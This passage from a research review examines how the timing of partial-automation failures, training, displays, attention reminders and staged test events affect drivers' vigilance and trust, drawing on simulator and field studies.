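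Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a fixed view of a device at the first encounter and that view hardens as the device keeps behaving the same way. The view is less likely to harden if the device behaves differently ten minutes later.

Another possible explanation is that checking is more useful when reliability keeps changing, because each check also helps people tell whether the automation is in a good or a bad period. That would give them a reason to keep checking even when the last few checks had found nothing wrong. Someone who has learned that reliability is constant, and how high it is, gains little from another check beyond finding the occasional failure. The experiment can't separate this explanation from Langer's, because nobody asked the participants what they thought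 the automation was doing.

The study also ended with a 20-minute run of failures, during which the automation corrected nothing and participants had to find all 32 malfunctions themselves. The constant group improved but never reached the alternating group's level. A run of failures can alert people who have stopped watching carefully, but here it didn't fully make up for their earlier inattention.

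By contrast, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very well in the experiment where the meters were the only task, whether or not reliability was constant. Alternating reliability may therefore matter little for a driver who is only supervising, and more for one who is also using a phone.

A bigger problem with applying the results to cars is how often the automation failed. A 30-minute session works out to 6 failures at constantly high reliability, 11 or 16 with alternation, and 21 at constantly low reliability. Even the most reliable automation failed every five minutes on average. That might resemble a lane-keeping system that often needs small corrections, but not a car that very rarely fails to detect an obstacle.

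A car might need an unprompted correction once in 100 hours in good conditions and three and a half times as often in bad ones, the same ratio as in the study. If conditions alternated every ten minutes, the driver would experience a failure only about once in 44 hours. The driver could not tell from failures this rare that reliability was changing. They would have to infer it from something visible, such as rain or faded lane markings, and know which of these affected the system.

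### Expectations after a software update

A software update can suddenly change how reliable a car's automation is. Holland and Neyedli's results suggest that drivers who started with a poor version might not trust a better one much more, even after watching it succeed. An update that made the automation less reliable could be more dangerous. In their study, people who started with the reliable aid lost more accuracy as it got worse than the other group gained as its aid improved, yet their trust did not fall.

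Unlike the change in that experiment, an update happens at a definite moment and the manufacturer can announce it, which could help drivers adjust. A driver who knows the software is new has a reason to treat old failures as evidence about a different system, instead of waiting for enough new experience to outweigh them. But this makes sense only for the functions the update changed.

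## How the gap between failures affects monitoring

Researchers have studied gaps between failures ranging from under a minute to about two weeks, but someone with a good partly automated car could drive for months without seeing a failure. Short and long gaps may affect monitoring for different reasons. During a gap of minutes, the driver has to keep watching and may become tired or bored. Over a gap of months, the driver is mostly out of the car, so how well they cope with the next failure probably depends more on what they remember and expect.

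### Watching for minutes at a time

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunting submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more signals the longer they watched, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on monitoring by tank crews, describes how Mackworth then reproduced the decline with a simulated radar display. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. If driving follows the same course, a driver on an hour-long commute spends at least the last 25 minutes at the lower level of detection.

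*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) found a similar decline in a driving simulator. Participants supervised an automated car for 40 minutes and watched for road hazards. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they detected. They also found the work demanding and stressful.

The same researchers then ran a larger experiment to find out why. Sixty students sat in a simulated Level 2 car that drove through fog at about 97 km/h. They passed a car waiting at a junction every two or four seconds, depending on their group, and each car was visible for only a third of a second. About one in 19 of these cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. The automation supposedly could not detect this, and the students had to press a button when they saw it. Detection declined mostly between the first and second ten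 minutes and did not recover.

The gap between signals (the events people are watching for) usually affects how well people detect them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals, and detect them faster, when signals come more often. They also do better when the gaps are regular, presumably because they can tell when to pay attention. Performance can also decline more steeply over time when signals are rare. MITRE's *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research, lists low signal probability among the conditions that made the wartime decline worst, along with short and faint signals. In a study reported by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, people watched a screen of letters and numbers for 100 minutes and pressed a button whenever a symbol appeared or disappeared. These changes came every 100 seconds on average in some conditions and every 40 seconds in others.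 Responses slowed in every condition, but by far the most when the changes were rare and the screen was full.

In the fog experiment, however, the group with shorter gaps detected a smaller share of the dangerous cars. These students passed a car every two seconds and met a dangerous one every 38 seconds on average, compared with every 75 seconds for the other group. They also had twice as many harmless cars to check, so the effect of a gap seems to depend on how much a person has to inspect during it. A driver on a busy street may be more likely to miss a failure than a driver on an empty motorway, even if both cars fail equally often.

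### Overload, underload and expectation

Researchers disagree about what causes the decline. According to the overload account, sustained watching uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. According to the underload account, watching is so monotonous that attention drifts. A harder task should therefore speed up the decline if people are overloaded and slow it if they are bored.

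The fog experiment tested these predictions, and the researchers concluded that the results supported overload. Students detected fewer dangerous cars when the cars came faster and when they couldn't tell which side the next one would be on. Detection also declined most over the 40 minutes in the hardest condition (20%) and least in the easiest (6%), but that difference was not statistically significant. The results therefore show that a harder task lowers detection overall, which both camps could probably accept, but not whether it makes detection fall faster.

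Even the easiest version required a decision every four seconds, which is much more inspection than a quiet motorway requires, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether boredom is the main problem there. Overload also doesn't explain some other results well. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed many signals throughout.

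People may also miss more signals because they learn how rare the signals are. Someone who expects few signals will want stronger evidence before reporting one, and so will make fewer false alarms but also detect fewer signals. This happened in the fog experiment, where the students became less willing to press the button as the drive went on. One car in ten had been dangerous during practice, nearly twice the share in the main drive. The researchers calculated that the students also became worse at telling safe cars from dangerous ones, so reduced willingness did not fully explain the missed signals. However, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* cites recent work in which changes in willingness to respond looked like a loss of that ability.

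A driver who is less willing to respond needs to be surer that something is wrong before taking over. This may have been true of the drivers who crashed on Victor and colleagues' test track. A longer gap without failures could make even a wide-awake driver wait longer to take over.

The three accounts suggest different effects of events during a long quiet drive. The entries below are inferences from each account, not experimental results.

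| Account | What changes as the driver keeps watching | Likely effect of a failure halfway through | Likely effect of a rest halfway through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overload | Mental resources run down | Little benefit, perhaps a further cost | Restores detection |
| Underload | Attention drifts | Rouses the driver | Helps if it breaks the monotony |
| Expectation | The driver expects fewer failures | Makes the driver expect another | Little effect |

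According to the underload and expectation accounts, the time since the last failure affects monitoring. If overload alone explains poor monitoring, the time since the last rest matters instead.

### Time on watch and time since the last failure

These two times usually increase together. In an experiment with a single failure, such as Molloy and Parasuraman's, they are the same, apart from any experience before the session.

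A French simulator experiment comes a little closer to separating the two. About 30 people watched a film of their choice while the car drove itself for ten minutes, then for an hour, then for another ten minutes. Each phase ended with a takeover request. After the hour-long phase, drivers took longer to respond, swerved more sharply to avoid the hazard and were drowsier than after a short phase. The length of the unbroken phase seems to matter more than the total time in the simulator, because if tiredness had kept building up over the whole session, the last takeover should have been the worst.

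The researchers recommended several short automated phases instead of one long one. Their results make that plausible, but they did not compare an hour of continuous automation with an hour split into six parts. Each takeover also ended the film, gave the driver something to do and reminded them that the car might need help, and any of these could have improved the next response. The drivers also weren't monitoring the car, because they were using it as a Level 3 system and relied on the takeover request.

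None of the experiments described so far varies only the time since the last failure. The spacecraft task used by Reichenbach and colleagues isolates the effect of having had an earlier failure, but not the effect of how long ago it happened. Their half-hour and two-hour groups differed in the time since the early failure, but also in time on watch and in the number of correct diagnoses since that failure.

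A better experiment would have everyone supervise a car for 50 minutes and then meet the same silent failure. Half of the drivers would have had an earlier failure at minute 5 and the other half at minute 40, giving gaps of 45 and 10 minutes. Both groups would have monitored the car for the same time and had the same number of failures. The earlier failure would still come at a different point in the session for each group, which is unavoidable when the session length is fixed. Giving everyone an hour of faultless driving on an earlier day would at least prevent the minute-5 group from meeting its first failure as complete beginners.

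Existing data from the fog experiment might also help if the dangerous cars came at irregular intervals. Researchers could then check whether students missed more of them after a long gap than after a short one within the same ten minutes. They would have to measure each gap from the last dangerous car the student noticed, since a missed car can't have alerted the student. The results might still not apply to real driving, because nothing happened when a student missed a car and the main drive gave no feedback. A driver who has just braked to avoid a crash may stay alert for much longer than someone who has just pressed a button.

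### Five drives over two weeks

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) studied repeated use of a partially automated driving system over several days. In a simulator in Munich, 45 people drove the same 25-minute city commute five times, with one or two days off between drives. They used a hands-off Level 2 system that tracked their gaze and issued a reminder if they looked away for more than five seconds at once, or for ten seconds in total within half a minute.

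For 22 of the drivers, the car handled everything until the last drive. For the other 23, it reached five system limits in every drive, or 25 in all, such as a two-lane left turn or heavy rain. Each time, it issued a takeover request four seconds before the automation switched off. About 19 minutes into the last drive, both groups met a silent failure. The car approached a construction barricade in its lane, did not respond to a 10 km/h sign 50 metres before it and kept going. At 30 km/h, a driver had just under six seconds from the sign to the barricade.

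| Measure | No announced limits (22 drivers) | Five announced limits per drive (23 drivers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Share of time looking away from the road | About 20% | About 20% |
| Length of single glances away | Increased over the first four drives | Increased slightly |
| Time looking at the instrument display | Lower | Higher |
| Acted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
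| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had experienced announced limits responded significantly sooner to the silent failure. If we picked one driver at random from each group, the one from the limits group would have responded sooner about two-thirds of the time. The counts of near misses and crashes point the same way but are too small to be strong evidence by themselves. Being used to warnings doesn't seem to have made drivers stop watching and wait for the next one, which Nkusi and colleagues had thought might slow their responses.

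The trust result is less convincing than it looks, because the limits group already trusted the system significantly less before the first drive, when it had not encountered any limits. The difference was only slightly larger before the fifth drive, after the group had encountered 20 limits. Much of the overall gap in trust may therefore have come from differences in who was in each group, or in what they read or heard about the system beforehand.

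The glance results are also hard to interpret. The share of time drivers spent looking away from the road hardly changed, but the attention reminders would have kept it low even if drivers had wanted to look away more. In the group without limits, single glances away from the road seemed to get longer over the first four drives, though the researchers did not test this change statistically. These glances became shorter again in the fifth drive, even before the barricade. Nkusi and colleagues suggest that people knew it was the last session and suspected that something would happen. If so, the study may underestimate how badly ordinary drivers would respond.

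The takeover requests appeared on the instrument display, so these drivers had a good reason to check it. Nkusi and colleagues treat the extra looks at the display as better monitoring, but it still showed the system as active during the silent failure, so looking at it more often could not have revealed the problem. These drivers may have responded faster for another reason, such as having taken back control so many times.

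This is good evidence that experience of announced limits can help with a later silent failure, but the comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers tested the group without announced limits in spring 2024 and the other group that autumn. More of the spring group had taken part in simulator studies before (64% against 35%), and fewer drove every day (14% against 35%).

The study provides even less evidence about spacing. Both groups had the same days off, and they differed in the number of limits as well as in how recently they had encountered one. The drivers without limits had completed about two hours of automated driving over roughly two weeks without any trouble, while the others had probably had a takeover request within the last few minutes. An experiment could test spacing by giving every driver five limits, all in the first drive for one group and one in each drive for the other.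 Nkusi and colleagues list the timing and sequence of critical events among the questions for future research.

Average trust rose slightly during the early drives and fell slightly over the days off between them, and these changes became smaller as the drivers gained experience. The researchers chose gaps of one or two days because Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve suggests that people forget most within about 30 hours. This is a reasonable way to choose a gap, but Ebbinghaus studied lists of meaningless syllables. A driver may remember a frightening failure for years, or may remember that it happened but forget how it began.

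### Short drives and four-week trials

In *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, Mishler (2019) had 122 students take seven drives in one session, with about 40 minutes of driving in total. The gaps between drives were just long enough to fill in a trust questionnaire. At the end of the fourth drive, the car met roadworks in its lane. It avoided them for one group, issued a takeover request about six seconds beforehand for another, and drove towards them without warning for the third.

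Trust rose over the first three drives, then fell by similar amounts after the takeover request and after the silent failure. It rose again during the last three drives, about 15 minutes of faultless driving, but did not return to its earlier level. In the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, trust recovered fully within about 11 minutes. The results may differ because Mishler told the students to rate the system over all the drives together, so their later ratings were supposed to take the failure into account.

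Only one of the 42 students who received the takeover request crashed, compared with 26 of the 42 who got no warning. Mishler had shown everyone a takeover request during practice and told them that there was a small chance of another, so some of the students without a warning may have been waiting to hear one. Nkusi and colleagues had thought that people might rely on warnings in this way, but did not find that they did.

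Across three driving experiments, crash rates in silent failures were lower after longer runs of faultless driving. This suggests that longer runs are not the main reason people respond badly to these failures.

| Experiment | Faultless automated driving before the silent failure | Time available to respond | Drivers who crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mishler | About 20 minutes | About 6 seconds | 26 of 42 (62%) |
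| Victor and colleagues | 30 minutes | About 3 seconds | 21 of 76 (28%) |
| Nkusi and colleagues, group without limits | About 2 hours over two weeks | About 6 seconds | 2 of 22 (9%) |

The studies differ in too many other ways to show that longer gaps make drivers safer. Mishler's students sat at a desk with a single screen and approached the roadworks at nearly 90 km/h, whereas the drivers in Munich were going much more slowly, had passed a speed sign and received reminders when they looked away. The drivers on the test track were in a real car. These differences evidently affected the crash rate far more than the length of the gap did. The gap could still have an effect, but only an experiment that keeps the hazard and the car the same would reveal it.

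In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) report on a field trial in which 29 people used a Volvo with a Level 2 system on real roads for four weeks. In two of the three groups, drivers were more likely to be distracted by something in their hands, or to have both hands off the wheel, in weeks three and four than in weeks one and two. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had found the same increase. The third group was highly distracted from the start. Reagan and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have done much of their driving in conditions where the system works well.

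That explanation fits the idea that people relax after seeing a system succeed, but the trials can't test it directly because the analysis compares periods of use and doesn't relate distraction to how recently the car made a mistake. Two drivers in their fourth week might behave very differently if one had needed to correct the steering that morning and the other hadn't done so since the first day. Video from such trials might answer the question if researchers noted every correction and measured how long the driver's behaviour changed afterwards.

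### How long a driver might wait

Suppose a car has one silent failure per 100 hours on average, the failures occur at random, and the driver uses the system for one hour a day. These numbers are assumed for illustration and don't describe any real car. The chance of getting through t hours without a failure is then

chance of no failure = e^(−t/100)

This chance falls to one half when t is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3 hours, so half of all drivers would wait more than about 69 days for their first failure. The average wait is longer, at 100 days, because some drivers wait a very long time. About one in ten would go 230 days without a failure.

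| Period of use | Driving time | Chance of at least one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A typical 40-minute experiment | 0.7 hours | 0.7% |
| Five 25-minute drives | 2.1 hours | 2% |
| Four weeks at an hour a day | 28 hours | 24% |
| One year at an hour a day | 365 hours | 97% |

At this rate, about three-quarters of drivers would finish a four-week trial without a failure. If their behaviour changed as it did in the Volvo trials, most would already be more distracted by the time their first failure came. Yet nearly all of them would experience one within a year, so a driver could not reasonably ignore the risk.

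The gaps between later failures follow the same formula. About 7% of them would be shorter than a week, and half would be longer than 69 days. A driver who has had two failures in a week might think the car is getting worse, and a driver who has had none for three months might think the fault has gone, even though the rate hasn't changed in either case. If drivers knew the rate, a long gap wouldn't help them predict the next failure. Real drivers don't know it, so they have some reason to become more confident as hours pass without a failure. But that confidence can reduce their monitoring while the chance of a failure in the next hour stays at 1%.

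### When failures become rarer but harder to catch

A manufacturer that makes failures rarer improves safety directly, but also gives drivers less reason to watch. What matters for accidents is the rate of failures that neither the car nor the driver handles:

unhandled failures per hour = failures per hour × share that drivers miss

If a car fails once every 100 hours and its drivers miss 5% of the failures, there is one unhandled failure per 2,000 hours. If an improved car fails once every 1,000 hours, but its drivers miss 30% of the failures because they have become used to a car that works, there is one unhandled failure per 3,333 hours. In this example, making failures ten times rarer reduces unhandled failures by a factor of only about 1.7.

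If 100,000 people each drove for an hour a day, there would be 50 unhandled failures a day with the older car and 30 with the newer one. The newer car is still safer, and it would lose that advantage only if drivers missed half of its failures. If they kept missing only 5%, there would be 5 unhandled failures a day instead of 30.

No experiment supports the rise from 5% to 30%. The test-track and simulator results show that shares of this size can occur, but not how the share changes as failures become rarer. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between constantly low and constantly high reliability. Their groups were small and their failure rates very high, but the result is a reason not to assume that detection falls steadily as the gap grows.

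The calculation also treats all failures as equally hard to notice and equally dangerous. Engineers may find it easiest to remove the common, obvious failures, such as drifting on a bend, and leave the strange ones. Drivers might then miss a larger share of the remaining failures even if they watched as carefully as before. To measure the effect of the gap itself, an experimenter would have to make failures rarer without changing their type.

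### From laboratory gaps to gaps on the road

In the fog experiment, dangerous cars came every 38 or 75 seconds. A gap of 100 hours is 4,800 times as long as one of 75 seconds, and no one knows how detection changes between the two. Estimates of how much detection falls when signals become rarer therefore can't be extended to a car that fails a few times a year.

The decline within a session probably carries over better to real driving, because it depends on continuous watching, which drivers are also supposed to do on a long trip. It could happen again on every trip. A driver 40 minutes into a commute may be less ready for a failure than in the first five minutes, however long ago the last failure was. The size of the decline is uncertain, since road traffic is more varied than a row of identical cars in fog.

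Experience with frequent signals may also help people somewhat after signals become rare. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports several experiments in which people trained with frequent signals later detected more than people trained with rare ones, even when signals were equally rare for both groups in the test. These results don't establish whether the benefit would last through months between failures, or whether it would apply to a kind of failure the driver has never seen.

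Long gaps between failures on the road also combine calendar time with hours of use. A commuter who drives for an hour a day takes 69 days to build up 69 hours of faultless use, while a professional who drives the same system for eight hours a day takes nine. If the commuter responded worse to the next failure, forgetting would be a likely reason, but if both responded equally badly, the hours of faultless use would be a better explanation. Researchers comparing them would need to allow for the professional's greater driving skill and longer days, perhaps by lending the same car to ordinary drivers and asking some to use it a little every day and others to use it a lot for a short time.

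## Designing warnings, reminders and practice

Engineers can't schedule a car's real failures, but they can change what drivers experience before and between them. They can have drivers rehearse failures before their first trip, display what the car has detected, remind drivers to watch the road, or stage harmless test events during long periods without trouble. Researchers have tested several of these ideas, but mostly with failures that came with a warning or only minutes apart, which are easier cases than a silent failure after months of good service.

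### Practice before the first drive

Practice targets the first-failure effect by letting drivers make their first mistakes safely. Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, tested three kinds of training on 84 people who had little or no experience of such cars. A quarter of them received no training. The others spent about an hour learning what the sensors could and couldn't do and how control passes between car and driver, including in three urgent takeovers. One group watched this on a screen. The other two practised it in a virtual-reality headset, one with a game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals.

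Everyone then used a simulated Level 3 car while watching a nature documentary. Three times, another car blocked the lane and the system issued a takeover request, giving them ten seconds to respond.

| Preparation | Score on knowledge test | Average time to take over at the first urgent request | Moderate or severe dizziness during the tour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.7% | 4.63 seconds | No tour |
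| Video | 46.1% | 3.72 seconds | Not reported |
| Virtual reality, game controller | 63.0% | 2.94 seconds | 23% |
| Virtual reality, wheel and pedals | 65.8% | 2.83 seconds | 38% |

By the second request, the groups no longer differed significantly in how fast they took over. The people who had practised with a wheel and pedals also held their lane more steadily after the first takeover, but this advantage soon disappeared too. People apparently learned about as much from one or two real takeovers as from an hour of preparation. The preparation is still useful, because the first urgent request on a real road may be the dangerous one, and the next may not come for months.

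The tours may have helped mainly the slowest people. Takeover times were more than twice as spread out in the unprepared group as in the group with the wheel and pedals, much like the long tail of slow responses among the aided students in the radar task. (The reported statistics imply that this comparison covered only 72 of the 84 people, although the paper mentions missing data for only three.)

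Preparation also raised trust early in the drive. In the unprepared group, the average rating rose from 3.73 after the first part of the drive to 5.18 after the third, while the two virtual-reality groups started higher and didn't change significantly. All groups ended at similar levels. The tours seem to have given people trust that they would otherwise have gained later, from using the car. Early trust may suit a Level 3 car that reliably asks for help, but it would be a doubtful benefit in a Level 2 car that sometimes fails without warning.

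The participants drove soon after their tour, with an optional half-hour break in between. A buyer who takes the tour at a dealership might not face a first emergency until much later. Ebnali and colleagues therefore suggest refresher training, but they did not test how quickly the benefit fades. Every event in their study was an announced system limit, so the participants practised responding to a request and never had to notice a problem unaided.

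### What rehearsed failures teach

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment that did include silent failures. It ran on the spacecraft simulation that Reichenbach and colleagues later used. The researchers trained 24 engineering students to work with the diagnostic aid and told all of them that it could fail. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the researchers made sure that those students found out. For the other half, it detected all ten.

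In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly, then missed the tenth and gave no alarm. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked this fault until the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. (One student dropped out of the analysis, and the percentages seem to correspond to 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11.) When the aid missed another fault a little later, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the unpractised students had learned nearly as much from one real miss as the others had from their training.

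The session ended with a wrong diagnosis from the aid, which about three-quarters of the students followed, with almost equal numbers in both groups. Practising with misses had led students to look up more information while the aid was quiet, about 19 readings a minute instead of 14, but not to check its diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups looked up only about 60% of the readings needed to check a diagnosis.

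Bahner and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment from their laboratory, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they seem to have paid no more attention than others when the aid gave no alerts. Practice can therefore have the same effect as a first failure on the job, but perhaps only for the kind of failure people have practised.

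It makes some sense for people to distrust an alarm but still trust a diagnosis if only the alarm has failed. However, this makes training more demanding. Bahner and colleagues recommend rehearsing the failures of every automated function, which for a car would include drifting out of the lane, failing to respond to an obstacle and braking for no reason. Training also can't cover failures the manufacturer hasn't discovered yet.

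It isn't clear that the training worked by making people more watchful. The students who noticed the first miss had not checked measurably more than those who overlooked it. A comparison of about 21 people could easily fail to detect a real difference, but the practised students may also have been better at recognising a miss when they saw the readings, which would help explain why the benefit didn't extend to wrong diagnoses.

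A similar experiment tested people a week after training. Those who had trained with automation that missed faults were very likely to follow it when it later misdiagnosed one, so practice with misses still didn't seem to prepare people for misdiagnoses. The training had also produced differences in trust, but these disappeared during the three-hour test.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome poor monitoring of automation and that training doesn't prevent people from going along with an aid's errors. The spacecraft results contradict this less than they may seem to. Practising with a system that works only gives people more experience of it working, whereas the students had practised with one that failed. Even so, about a fifth of them overlooked the next miss.

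The closest rehearsal for the problem on Victor and colleagues' test track would be an object in the lane that the car does not respond to. A driving simulator or headset could present this cheaply and safely. A useful experiment would be to add such an event to a familiarization tour, then test drivers months later on the same failure and a different one.

### Explaining failures before and after they happen

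An explanation of a failure may affect how far trust falls and how soon it returns. Two German simulator experiments repeatedly measured people's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, while they used a Level 3 car on a motorway and played a game on a tablet.

In the first experiment, with 31 people, trust fell after a takeover request and then recovered. Half of the participants later experienced a malfunction, in which the car signalled a fault, slowed and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after more faultless driving. A second takeover request near the end also lowered trust. It hadn't recovered by the final rating, but that rating came soon after the request.

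The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether information given beforehand could prevent the dip. The researchers told some participants that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop, and had them experience such a stop during practice. When the malfunction came in the main drive, their trust barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67. Among people who received neither the explanation nor the practice, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13. Learning about the weakness in advance did not significantly reduce trust before the drive.

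The explanation and the practice came together, so this comparison can't show which of them helped. In the first experiment, everyone had experienced a malfunction during practice without learning the cause, and trust still fell by 0.63 points when the malfunction came again. The explanation may therefore have mattered more than the practice. But the groups that experienced the malfunction in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 people, and a significant dip in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the two differed.

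A smaller dip in trust is an improvement if the malfunction is rare and the car always stops safely, because drivers then have little reason to trust the car less. If the malfunction is common or the car sometimes fails to stop, steady trust ratings would be a sign of overtrust.

Explanations after a failure could help people regain trust where they have good reason to. Most of the French drivers Manchon and colleagues studied couldn't explain why their car had zigzagged. Suppose a message from the car had explained afterwards that the lane markings were missing and that the car couldn't steer reliably without them. The drivers could then have distrusted the car on unmarked roads and trusted it again elsewhere, without needing half an hour of good driving to learn the difference.

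Trust is a poor measure of how good an explanation is, because denying the failure also protected trust in Mangalindan and colleagues' delivery robot. A better test would be whether the explanation leads drivers to watch more closely where the failure could happen again, without watching more closely elsewhere.

A car cannot immediately explain a silent failure, because it has not detected it. The manufacturer might be able to work out an explanation later, using the driver's sudden braking or steering to find the moment of failure and recordings to see what the car had and hadn't detected. This would require storing video, which some drivers would dislike, and the explanation would sometimes be wrong. A driver who is wrongly told that glare hid a parked truck from the car may relax on cloudy days, even though the car is just as likely to miss a truck then.

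### Displays that reveal a missed hazard

Many of the drivers who crashed on the test track saw the object and waited for the car to brake. If a display marked everything the car had detected, such a driver could see from the missing mark that waiting was useless.

Wang and colleagues tested displays of this kind in 2026 with forty-eight drivers supervising a simulated car. One display projected coloured boxes onto the driver's view of the road, around the objects the car had detected. Another showed the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, a third combined the two, and a comparison group had no display. Each driver met six silent failures, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. In these failures, the first display left out the box around the hazard, the second showed a path that ran into the hazard, and the combined display did both.

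Drivers took over in 85.5% of the failures the researchers analysed, on average with about a second to spare. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they took over. Drivers with the boxes reported better situation awareness (a grasp of what was around them and what would happen next) than drivers with no display, and drivers who reported better awareness were more likely to take over. Wang and colleagues combined these two results to estimate each display's indirect benefit to takeovers, which was statistically significant for all three displays.

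This indirect benefit is weaker evidence than a direct one. Drivers rated their awareness after each failure, when they already knew whether they had taken over. Someone who had just avoided a pedestrian would report having understood the situation well. Part of the link between awareness and success may therefore come from success raising the ratings. There were only 12 drivers per display, so a useful direct effect could also have gone undetected.

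Showing the planned path and the boxes together produced less awareness than the boxes alone, perhaps because the combined display cluttered the view. The planned path raised trust ratings, which ran from 0 to 91, by about 16 points on its own and 21 points with the boxes, compared with no display. But drivers gave these ratings only after situations in which the car had failed. A display that makes people trust a failing car more, without clearly helping them take over, could do harm.

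Darkness affected takeovers more than the display did. Drivers took over far less often at night and had about 0.6 seconds less to spare when they did. The paper reports lower driver awareness at night in its results but higher awareness in its discussion, so its suggestion that darkness makes drivers more vigilant is hard to assess.

The failures also occurred roughly every five minutes, after a practice failure that showed everyone what to expect. A driver whose display has been right for months may stop checking whether each object has a box. Noticing a missing box takes effort, and few people would keep checking if the boxes were nearly always there. The display could even strengthen the expectation that the car has everything under control.

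### Reminders and the gaps between them

Attention reminders address the gradual loss of monitoring during long periods without failures. A camera or steering-wheel sensor detects when the driver has looked away or let go for too long, and the car gives a warning that becomes more insistent if the driver doesn't respond. Some cars eventually slow down and lock the driver out of the automation.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 drivers new to partial automation who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. The drivers responded faster to reminders as the month went on, and fewer reminders escalated in the second half. But they also looked away from the road more, spent more time on other activities and triggered more first-stage reminders. There were 16 lockouts, which became less frequent over time. The drivers had learned how the reminder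 sequence worked and used the periods between reminders to do other things.

This study was small and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how distracted the drivers would have been without reminders. They might have been much more distracted. Mueller and colleagues argue that robust safeguards can teach safer habits, since drivers evidently learn from them. But the drivers learned to stop the warning, which isn't the same as learning to supervise the car.

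Even a strict rule can let drivers spend much of their time looking away from the road. In Nkusi and colleagues' simulator, drivers received a reminder if they looked away for five seconds at once, or for a total of ten seconds in half a minute. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds twice in every 30 seconds, or about a third of the time, and never receive a reminder. At 110 km/h, the car covers 150 metres in 4.9 seconds. An object that came into view three seconds ahead, as on the test track, could appear and be hit during a single permitted glance.

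A designer could shorten the time drivers may look away before a warning, or make that limit less predictable. Shorter limits would produce more warnings for drivers who were only checking a mirror or the navigation, and some might respond by switching the automation off. Regulations also fix some of these limits. Unpredictable limits would be harder to exploit, but drivers might find them unfair or think the system was broken.

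Learning also makes reminders less useful for identifying inattentive drivers. Slow responses were a warning sign in Tivesten and colleagues' study, but the drivers had used the car for only half an hour. After a month, a quick response may just mean the driver has got used to touching the wheel when the light comes on.

Better monitoring would not ensure that drivers act, since drivers crashed on Victor and colleagues' test track despite reminders. A reminder can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but the driver can't tell from it whether the car will stop for the object ahead.

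### Test events on ordinary drives

Most airport screeners will never see a real bomb, so airport security adds artificial threats. Software known as threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into the X-ray images of real bags, and the screener learns after responding that the threat was artificial. The inserted pictures give screeners something to find and let supervisors measure how well they search.

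A car could do something similar. It might drift a few centimetres within its lane until the driver steadied the wheel, or omit the box around a parked car that wasn't in its path and wait for the driver to press a button. Such events would shorten the time since the last failure, refresh what the driver had practised and reveal which drivers had stopped paying attention. The car could then restrict the automation for those drivers before a real failure.

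The spacecraft experiments give this idea some support. A single unannounced miss brought the unpractised students almost level with the others, and in the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, fewer people followed a wrong diagnosis if they had already encountered one. More frequent events should also help if drivers miss failures partly because they expect so few.

The most obvious objection to test events is that they could be dangerous. An artificial bomb on a screen is harmless, but a car that drifts on purpose could startle its driver into swerving. In the earlier example, a car fails once every 1,000 hours and drivers miss 30% of the failures. Suppose that a test every ten hours would cut that share to 5%. This would prevent one missed failure per 4,000 hours, but drivers would face 400 tests in that time. If more than one test in 400 caused something as serious as a missed failure,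 the tests would do more harm than good. Tests that appear only on a display would be safer but less like a real failure.

Test events could also reduce drivers' trust in the car more than its real failures justify. In the example, a driver would experience about 100 test events for every real failure and might conclude that the car was very unreliable. Just before the final failure in the spacecraft task, students who had received a wrong diagnosis early on still trusted the aid less than the others did. The car could tell the driver after each test that it was a test, as the X-ray software does. But a driver who receives that message a hundred times may assume that the next odd movement is also a test.

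That assumption would be dangerous if the car always corrected itself when the driver did nothing. Drivers would then wrongly learn from the tests that the car will always correct itself in the end. A missed test would therefore need a consequence, such as losing the use of the automation for the rest of the trip. Drivers would find that annoying, and manufacturers might be reluctant to sell a car that did it.

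People may also learn to tell tests from real failures. The Autopilot users learned the rhythm of the reminders within a month. If test events happened only on straight, empty roads, where they are safest, drivers would soon notice and relax everywhere else. If practice helps only with the kind of failure people have rehearsed, a driver who has learned to correct small drifts might still wait for the car to brake for an obstacle.

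### When the braking system itself is less sensitive

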